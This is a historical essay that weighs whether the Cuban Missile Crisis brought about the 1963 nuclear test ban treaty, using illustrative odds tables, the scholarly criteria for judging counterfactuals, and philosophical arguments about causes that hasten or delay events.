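All three knew these events firsthand, and Cousins had talked with Khrushchev for hours. But they were remembering a famous crisis that came before a famous treaty. People who know how events turned out tend to see what came earlier as leading to that outcome, so the three would probably have linked the crisis to the treaty even if one had not caused the other. People also tend to remember events as simpler than they were. Goodby recalled that the Russians had shown no interest in the limited draft during the year it was under discussion, but a month after it appeared, Khrushchev had offered, with a condition, to sign such a ban.

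Their closeness to events also varied with the subject. An American official could watch Kennedy change but had to guess about Khrushchev, whose change of mind is the one that needs explaining. Earlier testimony would be less exposed to hindsight. Seaborg (1964) recorded five interviews in June and July of that year, before later arms treaties made the test ban look like the first of a series. If he gave the crisis the same weight then as he did in 1981, his account would deserve more trust.

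### Multiplying the evidence

The ratios below start from even odds between the two explanations. A ratio above 1 favours the crisis explanation. They illustrate the judgements above, and another reader could fairly choose different ratios.

| Evidence | Chance if fear changed Khrushchev's mind | Chance if it did not | Ratio | Running odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages of 28 October | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
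| Letter of 19 December | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Deadlock over inspections | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.92 |
| No plain limited ban until late spring | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| Speech of 10 June | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| Offer of 2 July and its stated reason | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Inspections withdrawn, 15 July | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| Later testimony | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.92 |

Odds of 0.92 to 1 are a probability of about 48 percent, close to the starting 50 percent. Someone who started at 3 to 1 in favor of the crisis explanation would end at about 2.8 to 1. On these numbers, the documents give neither side much reason to change its view.

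Changing one ratio at a time shows which items carry the result:

| Change | Final odds | Probability of the crisis explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 48% |
| December letter worth 4 instead of 2 | 1.84 | 65% |
| December letter worth nothing (ratio 1) | 0.46 | 32% |
| Spring delay worth nothing (ratio 1) | 1.84 | 65% |
| Spring delay twice as damaging (0.25) | 0.46 | 32% |
| October messages worth 1.5 instead of 1.2 | 1.15 | 54% |
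| Testimony worth nothing (ratio 1) | 0.77 | 43% |

The December letter and the spring delay matter most. Two historians who agreed on those would disagree little about the rest. A historian who thinks the letter was sincere and the delay was natural reaches 79 percent, while one who thinks the letter was diplomatic courtesy and the delay was very telling reaches 19 percent.

### Clues that overlap

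Multiplying the ratios is strictly correct only if each one takes account of the evidence already counted. The ratio for the 15 July meeting most clearly fails this condition. Khrushchev had publicly offered a limited ban on 2 July, so under either explanation he could be expected to repeat the offer in private and lose interest in inspections. Setting that ratio to 1 raises the final probability from 48 to 54 percent.

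Larger groups of evidence overlap too. In the October messages, the December letter, the June speech and the later testimony, people connect Cuba with peace, which could have been the natural thing to say after such a fright. Together these items multiply the odds by 3.6. If they should multiply the odds by only 2, the probability falls to 34 percent. The deadlock, the delay and the two July items, which lower the odds, may all reflect Khrushchev holding out for a comprehensive ban until it failed. If those four together should multiply the odds by 0.5 instead of 0.26, the probability rises to 64 percent. Making both corrections brings it back to 50 percent.

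The table leaves out Thompson's tacit understanding because the American records conflict on whether he offered it. If he did, Khrushchev's July offer is easier to explain without fear, and the ratio for that offer should fall. Halving the ratio to 0.4 would bring the crisis explanation down to 32 percent. Dobrynin presumably reported his conversations with Thompson and Rusk to Moscow. His cables from late May and June 1963, with any notes Khrushchev's staff made on them, could show whether an offer from Thompson arrived before Khrushchev changed his mind.

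## What makes a historical counterfactual more than a guess?

A historical counterfactual is more than a guess if it makes one small, specific change to the past and then uses evidence and tested generalisations to work out what would have followed. We can trust its conclusions less the further they are from that change.

Historians need such reasoning here because no document can record what Khrushchev would have done in a year without the crisis.

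### Should historians ask "what if"?

Many historians have doubted that counterfactuals can be more than guesses. E. H. Carr dismissed them as a parlour game, and Michael Oakeshott called them "a monstrous incursion of science into the world of history". The political scientist Jack Levy sets out the case against them in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015). In this view, writers of counterfactuals pick a turning point arbitrarily, imagine what would have followed, and tend to reach the conclusion they wanted. Nobody can test the result directly, because the supposed condition never existed.

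The usual reply is that historians who explain anything are already making such claims. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that political scientists need counterfactuals to assess causes, though they often leave them implicit. He quotes Kenneth Waltz, who held that nuclear weapons did not create a world of two superpowers, because the United States and the Soviet Union would have far surpassed everyone else even if "the atom never been split". Carr did it too. He wrote that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik revolution, which implies that Soviet socialism would have developed differently without him, as Lebow (2000) points out in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*

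The reply needs a qualification, because some causes, like the first assassin's shot, have a backup. Levy notes that removing even a cause with a backup removes one way the outcome could come about, which presumably makes the outcome less likely. So a historian who credits the crisis with the treaty will usually have to say something about how likely the treaty would have been without the crisis.

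The reply also shows only that historians cannot avoid counterfactuals, not that they are good at them. Lebow, a political scientist, is more optimistic, because he thinks factual and counterfactual history differ only in degree. Historians rarely have a document that proves a motive, so they infer it from a leader's goals, personality and past behaviour. To judge how much Mikhail Gorbachev mattered to the end of the Cold War, we would study his rivals for the Soviet leadership in 1985 in the same way. That seems right for a rival's first decisions, but it is less convincing for what he would have done five years later, in response to events that never took place.

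### The six criteria of Tetlock and Belkin

The six criteria below come from *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin drew up the first systematic rules for judging counterfactuals. They were especially concerned with what they called connecting principles, the general claims that lead from the antecedent to the consequent. The Nixon and Reagan examples are from Lebow.

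1. Clarity: say exactly what changes and what would follow. "A tougher Kennedy would have restrained Khrushchev" is too vague to judge until someone names the occasion and the Soviet action he would have prevented.
2. Consistency of the linking principles: the assumptions must fit with one another and with the antecedent. Suppose Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election and bombed the missile sites in Cuba. So hawkish a president would probably have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961, and there might have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in.
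3. Minimal rewrite: change as few established facts as possible. To remove Ronald Reagan from the end of the Cold War, move the bullet that wounded him in 1981 by a few millimetres, rather than invent a way for him to lose in 1980.
4. Fit with theory: rely on principles that agree with well-established theories. "A democratic Soviet Union would have avoided the Cold War" relies on the theory that democracies keep peace with one another.
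5. Fit with statistical generalisations: check that the known regularities support the principle. For the democratic Soviet Union, that means checking how often democracies have actually fought each other.
6. Implications that can be checked: find something the principle predicts in the real world. If American firmness restrained Soviet leaders, they should have made fewer challenges after Washington had stood firm.

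Levy thinks historians often break the second rule. The standard example is the economic historian Robert Fogel's calculation that without railways, the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century. Fogel assumed that Americans would have developed the motor car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that people who could build cars could also have built trains.

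Not everyone accepts that the antecedent needs a believable history. *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (Virmajoki 2020) gives the example of a bacteria culture that doubles every hour and has reached 4,000 cells. It could not have reached 8,000 by then, but we can still say that 8,000 would have become 16,000 an hour later, because bacteria double in the same way however they came to be there. Nixon's options in October 1962, however, would have depended on what he had done in April 1961, so we can't just imagine him becoming president on the day the spy planes found the missiles.

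The third and fourth criteria are hard to meet together. Lebow notes that most theories of international relations are about large factors, such as whether states are democracies or how many great powers there are. Changing these would mean rewriting decades of history. Small changes, such as an illness or a missed shot, make believable antecedents, but theories of politics usually don't cover them.

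Lebow distinguishes counterfactuals that require only plausible changes to history from those that require miracles. Archduke Franz Ferdinand could easily have survived his visit to Sarajevo in 1914, because his car stopped in front of his assassin only after a wrong turn. A Cold War without nuclear weapons would require a miracle, because it would mean undoing a century of physics and politics. Imagining a miracle can help test whether a theory makes sense, but it is a poor way to find out what caused a particular event. Khrushchev deciding against sending missiles to Cuba is much closer to a plausible change than to a miracle.

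### How far can we follow the consequences?

James Fearon thinks we can follow the consequences of a counterfactual only a short way. In his chapter of the 1996 book, he compares history to cellular automata, simple computer models in which each cell changes according to rules and the state of its neighbours. The patterns are regular for a few steps but can become irregular later, even though the rules never change. He concludes that we should judge a counterfactual only when we understand the mechanisms well and the distance in time and space is too short for those mechanisms to interact and produce chaos.

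Lebow calls this rule extraordinarily restrictive, because even small changes usually have several effects. Another contributor, Steven Weber, complains that it encourages researchers to vary only the causes they already think they understand. Fearon offers a more modest alternative, which is that we may be able to say the actual outcome would not have happened without some event, even if we can't say what would have happened instead.

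Lebow is cautious about counterfactuals because each added step makes the whole story less likely. In his example, Mozart lives to 65 and invents a musical style that holds back romanticism, and this weakens nationalism and so prevents both world wars. If the story has five steps, and each has a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 3 percent chance. With eight steps, the chance is less than half a percent. Even if each step has a 90 percent chance, a five-step story has only a 59 percent chance.

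The arithmetic applies to one particular route. It does not follow that the actual outcome was inevitable, since what happened was also one path among many. A broad outcome, such as "some test ban by 1965", may be quite likely even if each detailed story leading to it is not. Lebow therefore wants researchers to say whether they are predicting one specific world, a group of similar worlds, or any world other than ours.

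Even if one event is removed, later events may also lead to the same outcome. In 1965 a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku helped to set off the escalation of the Vietnam War. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would come along soon. If he was right, preventing that attack would have changed little. People who think the test ban would have come without the Cuban Missile Crisis are making a similar argument.

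Levy calls these "redirecting counterfactuals" and uses one against Lebow. Lebow had argued that if Franz Ferdinand had lived, Russia's growing strength would have forced the German army to adopt a more defensive plan by 1917, making a world war much less likely. Levy replies that Germany's leaders would have foreseen this and had a strong reason to fight before it happened. His objection is good because it relies on what the people involved could foresee. A counterfactual that changes one government's choice and assumes everyone else would have acted as before is usually too simple.

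### Levy's revision

Levy's 2015 article is probably the closest thing political science has to a current standard for counterfactual analysis. It is part of a symposium on the subject in the journal Security Studies, one of four symposia on research methods. According to ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, these symposia usually consist of a long essay on the state of the art followed by three short commentaries.

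Levy keeps clarity, consistency and the minimal rewrite, but combines the last three of the original six into one requirement, that the argument fit well-established generalisations and the evidence for them. He does not insist on statistics, since security studies has few firm statistical laws. No data set could show whether Al Gore would have invaded Iraq in 2003. In his book on that question, Frank Harvey examines Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the faulty intelligence any president would have received, and concludes that Gore would probably have gone to war too.

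Levy then adds four criteria:

- The story must be accurate about conditions at the moment when history divides.
- It should cover a short period, or admit to much greater uncertainty.
- It must consider events that could bring back the original outcome.
- The analyst should compare it with the best rival counterfactual and judge both by the same rules.

He also refines the minimal rewrite, arguing that the best antecedents replace an unlikely event that happened with one that was likely at the time but did not happen. The plot against Franz Ferdinand was more likely to fail than to succeed, so its failure makes an excellent antecedent.

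Levy wants researchers to combine counterfactuals with process tracing and, where possible, a real case that resembles the imagined world, rather than use them alone. He also warns that predicting what would have followed a change in the past is as hard as forecasting the future. He finds it ironic that some scholars use counterfactuals to show how easily history could have changed, then describe the alternative as if it could only have gone one way.

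### Would a tougher Kennedy have kept the missiles out of Cuba?

Kennedy's policy in October 1962 rested partly on a counterfactual. According to Lebow, Kennedy believed that Khrushchev sent the missiles because he doubted the president's resolve, and would not have sent them if Kennedy had taken a stronger stand at the Bay of Pigs or over Berlin. Kennedy reasoned that he now had to force the missiles out to prevent a more serious challenge in Berlin.

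Many of his officials and many scholars later repeated the claim. It fitted the popular account of the crisis as a triumph of toughness, which dominated until the mid-1980s, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. Lebow writes that there was no evidence for the claim, but that it helped shape later American policy, including the intervention in Vietnam.

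In "Back to the Past", a chapter of the 1996 book, Lebow and Janice Gross Stein tested the counterfactuals behind both leaders' decisions, using Soviet and American archives and interviews with former officials. They had spent several years studying this and other Cold War crises, collecting documents in four countries.

They concluded the opposite of what Kennedy believed, that Khrushchev hid the missiles because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve. He thought Kennedy was preparing to invade Cuba and would send the navy to stop any ships openly carrying missiles there. If so, an even tougher Kennedy would have given him more reason to protect Cuba. In *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction* (2009), Lebow adds that evidence from the end of the Cold War shows Soviet leaders never doubted American resolve.

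Other evidence suggests that Khrushchev was reacting to American strength. *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (Schwarz, 2013) follows the historian Sheldon Stern in treating the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey as a key reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba. In May 1962, when he reportedly decided to send them, he complained to a confidant that the Americans "have surrounded us with bases on all sides".

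The secrecy is weaker evidence than it first appears. A leader who thought Kennedy was irresolute might still have hidden the missiles, because a hesitant opponent would find it easier to accept missiles already in place than to let them be installed in plain view. Lebow also admits that he and Stein never found hard evidence of the motives behind some of the main decisions. Khrushchev gave different officials different reasons, and may not have known which mattered most.

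A rival explanation centres on Berlin. According to an ISSF review, Llewellyn Thompson, an adviser who went through Khrushchev's September letter with Kennedy, connected the missiles with Khrushchev's threat to settle the Berlin question after the American elections. If Thompson was right, Khrushchev's fear of an invasion of Cuba is a weaker guide to how he would have responded to a firmer American stand in Berlin.

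The original claim also combines two very different scenarios, one at the Bay of Pigs and one in Berlin. If Kennedy had sent American troops to the Bay of Pigs, they might have overthrown Castro. Khrushchev would then have had no ally in Cuba to send missiles to, whatever he thought of Kennedy. It could therefore be true that a tougher Kennedy would have prevented the missiles, even if the theory about resolve is false. A firmer stand in Berlin would be a better test because it would leave Castro in power.

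Lebow and Stein's study gives good reason to reject the confident version of Kennedy's claim, but less reason to be confident of the opposite, that more toughness would have made the deployment more likely. It is easier to show that a counterfactual lacks support than to establish what would have happened instead.

### Counterfactuals of convenience

The belief about Kennedy's resolve was part of a wider habit. According to Lebow, Cold War scholars commonly invented counterfactuals to suit their theories. As evidence, he cites George Breslauer's chapter in the same book, on counterfactual reasoning in Western studies of Soviet politics and foreign relations, and a chapter by Richard Herrmann and Michael Fischerkeller on American policy toward Iran. So many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was bent on expansion that they readily accepted weak counterfactuals that fit this belief.

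Deterrence is the use of threats to prevent an attack. When the Soviet Union did not seize West Berlin, scholars credited American threats and assumed that it would otherwise have attacked. When it put missiles in Cuba, they said the threats had been too weak. Lebow points out that such reasoning confirms the theory whatever happens. The sixth criterion is meant to rule out such reasoning, because a principle that fits both attack and restraint gives us no prediction to check. Herrmann and Fischerkeller found that the opposing theory, which held that Soviet policy was mainly defensive, was no easier to test.

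Breslauer also discusses an old argument about whether Soviet communism would have developed differently if Lenin had lived longer or someone other than Stalin had succeeded him. Scholars have not settled it, but Lebow thinks they gained from trying because they had to state their assumptions about Stalin, the Communist Party and the Soviet state, and could then look for evidence about them.

Breslauer doubts that historians can meet the demand for well-established theory, since fifty years of research on political behaviour had produced no accepted laws. Tetlock and Belkin were disturbed that each school of thought could produce counterfactuals to support its own views. Virmajoki is less worried, and suggests mapping the different pasts that each theory allows instead of looking for a single answer. This keeps the uncertainty visible, but anyone who wants to know whether the crisis mattered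 still has to decide which pasts were more likely.

### Luck in October 1962

Historians have also used counterfactuals to ask how easily the crisis could have ended in war. Lebow and Pelopidas (2023), in *Facing Nuclear War*, conclude that the risk of unintended and runaway escalation was higher than people generally assume. Martin Sherwin (2020) gives several reasons why the crisis ended peacefully, including Kennedy's refusal to follow the Joint Chiefs' advice to attack Cuba, but he also credits luck.

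The historian Voorhees takes a calmer view of the crisis. According to the History News Network's summary of his account, both leaders knew that the United States had about twenty times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and by the end they were almost competing to offer a generous settlement.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this disagreement. Suppose the crisis included ten separate incidents, such as the loss of the U-2 over Cuba, and each had a 5 percent chance of starting a war. If the incidents were independent, the chance of war would be 40 percent, even though each particular path to war was unlikely. If the leaders' caution halved the danger of every incident, the chance would fall to 22 percent. Voorhees's argument is a reason to prefer the lower figure, but even that is high for a war that neither leader wanted.

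A historian who begins the story of the test ban on 28 October 1962, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, leaves out the chance that the crisis could have ended in war and prevented any treaty.

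## What would probably have happened without the crisis?

Without the crisis, the three governments would probably not have had a test ban by the end of 1963. The estimated chance of a ban is about three in ten, based on illustrative probabilities. Most of the uncertainty is about whether Khrushchev would have stopped asking for a moratorium on underground tests if the crisis had not frightened him.

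### Three ways to remove the crisis

"No crisis" could mean that Khrushchev never sent the missiles, that American planes missed them until he announced them, or that Kennedy found them and settled the matter privately.

A small accident would have been enough for the United States to miss the Soviet missiles in October. Coleman, in *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*, notes that the CIA's flights over Cuba had gaps in their timing and routes, and that the first clear evidence came from a single flight on 14 October. But a later discovery would only have postponed the crisis. Kelly (2022), in *Diplomacy, Military Power Combined To Settle Superpower Dispute Over Missiles in Cuba*, quotes the historian Philip Zelikow's view that Khrushchev meant to unveil the missiles in November and use them to force a settlement over Berlin. Kennedy could hardly have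 ignored them, because the White House had warned in public on 4 September that "the gravest issues would arise" if offensive weapons appeared in Cuba. He would have faced a confrontation over Cuba and Berlin together, with more of the missiles ready to fire.

A private settlement would have needed an even smaller change. On 18 October, Gromyko told Kennedy in the Oval Office that his government was not putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy had seen the photographs two days earlier but kept quiet. He could have shown them to Gromyko and offered to trade the American missiles in Turkey. Khrushchev would still have received a threat of war, though in private, so this version would remove the public's fear but not his. The secret would also have been hard to keep. In a Gallup poll that September, 94 percent of Americans had heard about "our troubles with Cuba", and Senator Kenneth Keating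 was already claiming to have evidence of the missiles.

In the remaining scenario, Khrushchev never sends nuclear missiles to Cuba. The Shorenstein Center traces the idea of sending them to his visit to Bulgaria in mid-May 1962, when his defence minister told him that the American missiles in Turkey had become operational. His generals could then have persuaded him that American planes would spot the launch sites, and he could have sent Cuba only conventional weapons and anti-aircraft missiles. The summer of 1962 would still have looked much the same from Washington, with Soviet ships, a row in Congress and two Western draft treaties in Geneva.

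This version changes more months of history than the other two, but it changes the least of any that would actually avoid a confrontation, so it makes the best antecedent. It also leaves us less sure where the two sides would have stood in October. Khrushchev may have written to Kennedy about testing in September partly to cover the missiles, and if so, he would have had less reason to write without them.

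### The winter of 1962-63

The negotiators would have resumed work on 12 November, seven weeks before Kennedy's target date of 1 January 1963 for a three-environment ban. Khrushchev (1962) had written that he would not make Kennedy wait.

There is a decent case that Kennedy and Khrushchev would have agreed on a test ban by early spring 1963. Both said they wanted one, and they were arguing over whether to pause underground tests for about six months or five years. Khrushchev expected to visit the United States in late November, so they could have negotiated in person. In September, before the crisis, he had also written that both countries had already carried out enough test explosions, which is much the same reason he gave Harriman for a ban in July 1963.

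But neither leader had offered a compromise on the length of the pause, and when each side thinks the other should compromise, they can easily miss a deadline.

Berlin could also have wrecked the talks. Since 1958 Khrushchev had been threatening to sign a peace treaty with East Germany, which would then have controlled the Western powers' routes into West Berlin. He had promised to leave the subject alone until after the American elections. In a 29 September recording transcribed by Naftali and colleagues, Bohlen worried that Khrushchev would arrive in November convinced that the Americans would not fight for the city.

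Thompson was calmer, and thought Khrushchev felt bound to sign his treaty but did not want to run a real risk of war. He thought Kennedy could give Khrushchev a way out by letting East German guards man the checkpoints while still holding Moscow responsible for access. Bohlen replied that the East Germans would then harass the traffic. Kennedy asked why, if such a deal was available, Khrushchev had not signed in the last two years. Thompson said Washington had never let Khrushchev know it would accept the guards.

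According to Zelikow, the crisis ended this danger because Khrushchev lost the missiles he needed for leverage and quietly dropped his Berlin plan. The crisis could therefore have helped the test ban without changing anybody's mind about testing. This argument is weaker if the alternative is a history in which the missiles never sailed, since Khrushchev would not have had that leverage. He had threatened for four years to sign a peace treaty with East Germany without doing so, and a fifth year of threats seems more likely than a blockade of Berlin. A 70 percent chance that Berlin would have stayed quiet enough for a test ban through 1963 seems fair.

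### Did the crisis delay the treaty?

If the two leaders were about to compromise that winter, the crisis delayed the test ban by about seven months. It did at least disrupt the talks. Kuznetsov, who had led the Soviet side in Geneva in August, flew to New York on 28 October to negotiate over Cuba. Kennedy gave John McCloy, his senior disarmament negotiator, the same job. They and their colleagues argued about missiles, bombers and inspectors until 20 November, eight days after the test ban talks were due to resume.

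The larger effect may have come from a misunderstanding between Kuznetsov and Dean over the number of inspections, two days after Kuznetsov reached New York. It probably encouraged Khrushchev's December offer, which Kennedy welcomed as a possible start "down the road to an agreement". The two governments then spent the winter and spring negotiating a comprehensive ban, but never agreed on one. If Kuznetsov had stayed in his old job, they might have kept pursuing the smaller treaty.

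Gromyko's false denial about the missiles also did harm, because it made senators harder to persuade that, without inspections, Moscow would keep a promise about underground tests.

Still, the crisis could have delayed a treaty that would otherwise have been signed by early 1963, but such a treaty was unlikely. Above all, it required a compromise on the moratorium that neither leader had offered. Khrushchev also preferred a comprehensive ban before the crisis, and Dean could have left the same mistaken impression in Geneva in November without it. The Cuban negotiations occupied the diplomats for weeks rather than months.

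### The summer of 1963

If the spring of 1963 had come without an agreement, Khrushchev would still have had most of the reasons he actually had for settling for a partial ban. His test series was over, he was quarrelling with China, and the two sides would probably have been no closer on inspections. The case that Thompson and Rusk made to the Soviet ambassador for a partial ban did not depend on the crisis either. On this view, the envoys would have met in Moscow at about the same time and signed much the same text.

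But some of the pressure for a treaty would have been missing. The Soviet quarrel with China would have been less bitter if Beijing had had no retreat from Cuba to mock. Kennedy might still have made a speech about peace, but not one built around the danger of cornering a nuclear opponent. Khrushchev's change of mind puzzled people close to the talks. In *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27*, Taylor (1963), the general who chaired the Joint Chiefs, asked the secretary of state, "Why do the Russians want this treaty now?" and reminded him that Moscow had turned down similar offers in 1959, 1961 and 1962.

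The documents from that winter and spring suggest about even odds that fear from the crisis made the difference. If it did, there is perhaps a 15 percent chance that Khrushchev would still have given way in 1963 without the crisis, for some other reason. If it did not, the chance is perhaps 85 percent rather than higher, because the crisis also worsened the quarrel with China, and he might have waited longer without that. Averaging the two gives 50 percent.

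1963 could also plausibly have passed without a treaty, even if nothing dramatic had gone wrong. No agreement stopped either side from testing in the atmosphere. If the new Soviet test series that Washington expected had begun that spring, Kennedy would have had trouble promising restraint in June. Khrushchev's generals would again have had a series to finish, and both governments could have kept testing while their diplomats met in Geneva.

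### What the Joint Chiefs wanted

A treaty signed in Moscow would still have needed the American military's support. Burr and Montford judge that the Joint Chiefs could have doomed it by testifying against it.

The Joint Chiefs had already opposed a more ambitious treaty, the draft comprehensive ban, in the spring of 1963. Taylor argued on their behalf in *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* that the Soviets could cheat with explosions too small to detect. The Chiefs wanted any comprehensive ban to let the United States test legally below that size. A Senate committee under John Stennis backed their objections.

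A three-environment ban avoided that difficulty, but Kennedy was still unsure of the Joint Chiefs' support. On 9 July 1963, shortly before Harriman left for Moscow, Taylor told Kennedy in the Oval Office that several of the Chiefs had doubts (tape released by the John F. Kennedy Library, 2007). Kennedy feared that they would meet and vote against even an atmospheric ban, and that the vote would leak while Harriman was negotiating. "God we would be in a terrible shape," he said. He did not mind the Chiefs giving their views to Congress once he had presented his case.

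A week later, with the talks in Moscow a day old, the Chiefs put their objections on paper. In the Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), they called a limited ban "militarily disadvantageous" and wanted "overriding nonmilitary considerations" before accepting one. Some of their reasons were quite specific:

- The United States could not test bombs of 10 to 100 megatons, where the Soviets probably knew more.
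- It could not find out whether its buried missiles would survive a nearby explosion, including the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics.
- It would lose tests that helped in designing defences against missiles, and could not use small nuclear weapons in training exercises.
- The Soviets might get away with occasional secret tests, for instance high over remote parts of the southern hemisphere.

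They did concede that this treaty carried fewer risks than a comprehensive one.

By 12 August the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty. The Office of the Historian's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* gives their reasons. They thought the treaty might divide the Soviet Union further from China, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and reduce tension, and that these gains outweighed the technical losses. They asked for four safeguards: a vigorous underground testing programme, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests at short notice, and better means of catching violations. They worried most that "euphoria" in the West might make the allies stop spending on defence.

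They did not mention the missile crisis. They hoped partly for a lower risk of confrontation, and may have had Cuba in mind, but the advantage they stressed was the split between Moscow and Beijing. That split was already widening before October 1962, and Kennedy could have offered them the same safeguards without the crisis. So they would probably still have consented, with perhaps an 85 percent chance.

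An early treaty, by contrast, would almost certainly have come with some pause in underground tests, and the Chiefs' first condition was that those tests continue. A 50% chance that they would have consented may be too high an estimate.

### Kennedy's standing and the Senate

Kennedy's approval had been falling steadily before the crisis, apart from an odd jump after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, and Republicans planned to campaign on Cuba. Coleman writes that after the crisis it seemed highly likely that his prestige had grown markedly. A president who has just faced down Khrushchev is harder to accuse of weakness for signing a treaty with him.

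That argument is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. General prestige is different from authority on arms control, and nine months of politics separated the crisis from the treaty. Coleman also describes how quickly the national consensus was likely to fade as critics asked why Kennedy had not found the missiles sooner. Measuring the effect properly would require polls or private Senate headcounts on a test ban from before and after October 1962.

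The ratification fight suggests that Kennedy's word alone was not enough to persuade the Senate. Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, who led the two parties there, thought that senators still needed reassurance about nuclear defences, so Kennedy (1963) sent the two leaders a reassuring letter on 10 September. Burr and Montford credit ratification to years of campaigning against tests, White House lobbying and the Joint Chiefs' support.

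Cuba even became an argument against the treaty. According to TIME's *Defense*, the Republican senator Barry Goldwater indicated that he would oppose it unless the Russians withdrew their troops from the island. Without the missiles, there would have been fewer troops to object to. But Khrushchev would not have publicly backed down, and Kennedy would have entered 1963 still facing a Soviet-armed Cuba, with no victory to point to.

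Kennedy needed 66 of the 99 votes cast and got 80, so 15 supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat the treaty. That many might have deserted a weaker president if the Chiefs had also opposed him. With the Chiefs in favour, defections on that scale seem unlikely, so the chance of Senate consent is perhaps 90 percent.

### Multiplying the steps

Each probability in the table is conditional on the steps above it going well. The second column applies only if there is no treaty by April.

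| Step | Treaty by April 1963 | Treaty later in 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin stays quiet enough for talks | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Khrushchev and Kennedy settle the moratorium question | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The Joint Chiefs consent | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| The Senate consents | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| All four | 0.06 | 0.27 |

Without the crisis, there is a 6 percent chance of a treaty by April 1963. In the remaining 94 percent of cases, there is a 27 percent chance of one later that year, which adds 25 percentage points. The total chance of a treaty by the end of 1963 is therefore 31 percent, and the chance of no treaty is 69 percent. The 6 percent is also the chance that the crisis delayed a treaty that would otherwise have come by April.

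The moratorium question matters far more than the rest. Here is what happens to the total when one number for the later treaty changes:

| Change | Chance of a treaty by the end of 1963 |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Khrushchev did not need the fright (0.85 instead of 0.5) | 49% |
| He did need it (0.15) | 14% |
| Berlin more dangerous (0.5 instead of 0.7) | 24% |
| The Chiefs more stubborn (0.6 instead of 0.85) | 24% |
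| The Senate more hostile (0.7 instead of 0.9) | 26% |

Even if fear did not change Khrushchev's mind, the treaty had only about a 50% chance without the crisis. The real treaty did not look certain in advance, even to Harriman. The estimate may therefore be reasonable, even though people describe the treaty as nearly finished in October 1962.

For comparison, the same steps applied to the real history, starting on 28 October 1962, give a 62 percent chance of a test ban, twice the chance without a crisis. Berlin was now calmer (0.9) and Kennedy was stronger in the Senate (0.95). Khrushchev's chance of giving way is 0.85 whether or not he needed a fright to do so, because the crisis had frightened him. The estimate for the Chiefs is unchanged.

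That comparison leaves out the risk of war. Counting a 22 percent chance that the crisis ended in war lowers the 62 percent to 48. With a 40 percent chance of war, it falls to 37, which makes a test ban barely more likely with the crisis than without it.

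## Did the crisis change the outcome or only the date?

If a test ban would have stayed within reach for a decade without the crisis, the crisis probably changed only the date, but if the opportunity would have lasted two years or less, the crisis may well have decided whether there was a treaty at all. The opportunity would probably have lasted somewhere between two years and ten. Conditions were best before October 1964, when Khrushchev fell and China tested its first bomb, but the United States and the Soviet Union still signed treaties with each other later in the 1960s.

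On this view, the crisis was an accelerant, meaning that it made the test ban happen sooner but was not necessary for it.

### Why hastening counts and delaying does not

The philosopher Bennett pointed out in *Event-causation* (1987) that we readily call an event a cause of another if it hastens it, but hesitate if it delays it. In his example, April rain delays a forest fire from May to June, and nobody says the rain caused the fire. But when lightning starts a fire, we call it the cause without asking whether the forest would have burned later anyway, even though the lightning, like the rain, may have changed only the date of the fire.

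Bennett thinks timing is part of what "cause" means. To cause a fire is to make something burn at a certain time "rather than later or never". In that sense, the crisis caused the treaty if it brought the signing forward by a year. If it instead delayed a treaty that the governments would have signed by April 1963, it was not a cause.

The asymmetry is a problem for theories that define causes by what would have happened without them. Suppose a misunderstanding delays a couple's reconciliation and a marriage counsellor hastens it. Under such a theory, the misunderstanding is not a cause only if the earlier reconciliation that would have happened without it counts as the same event. The counsellor is a cause only if the later reconciliation that would have happened without counselling counts as a different event. These conditions conflict, because whether an early and a late reconciliation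 are the same event doesn't depend on which one actually happened. A test ban signed in 1965 would raise the same difficulty, because we could call it either the 1963 treaty signed late or a different treaty.

Jonathan Schaffer suggests that the asymmetry comes from our interest in intervening. A hastener closes off our chances to intervene while a delayer leaves them open, and we care more about what is final. Caroline Touborg replies that timing cannot be the whole explanation, because some delayers count as causes and some hasteners don't. In one of her cases, a man bitten by a snake would have died within two hours. An antidote saves him from the venom, but he dies of a reaction to the antidote twelve hours after the bite. The antidote delayed his death, but we still say it killed him. In another case, a change to a teaching timetable rules out an October holiday, so the traveller goes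 in September. The change hastened the trip, but she went in spite of it.

Touborg's own answer relies on what she calls security, meaning how different the world would have to be at a given moment for an event not to happen. She thinks we call something a cause only if the outcome would have been less secure without it. If lightning is due in both May and June, both strikes would have to miss for the forest to survive. Without the May strike, only the June one would have to miss, so the fire would be less secure.

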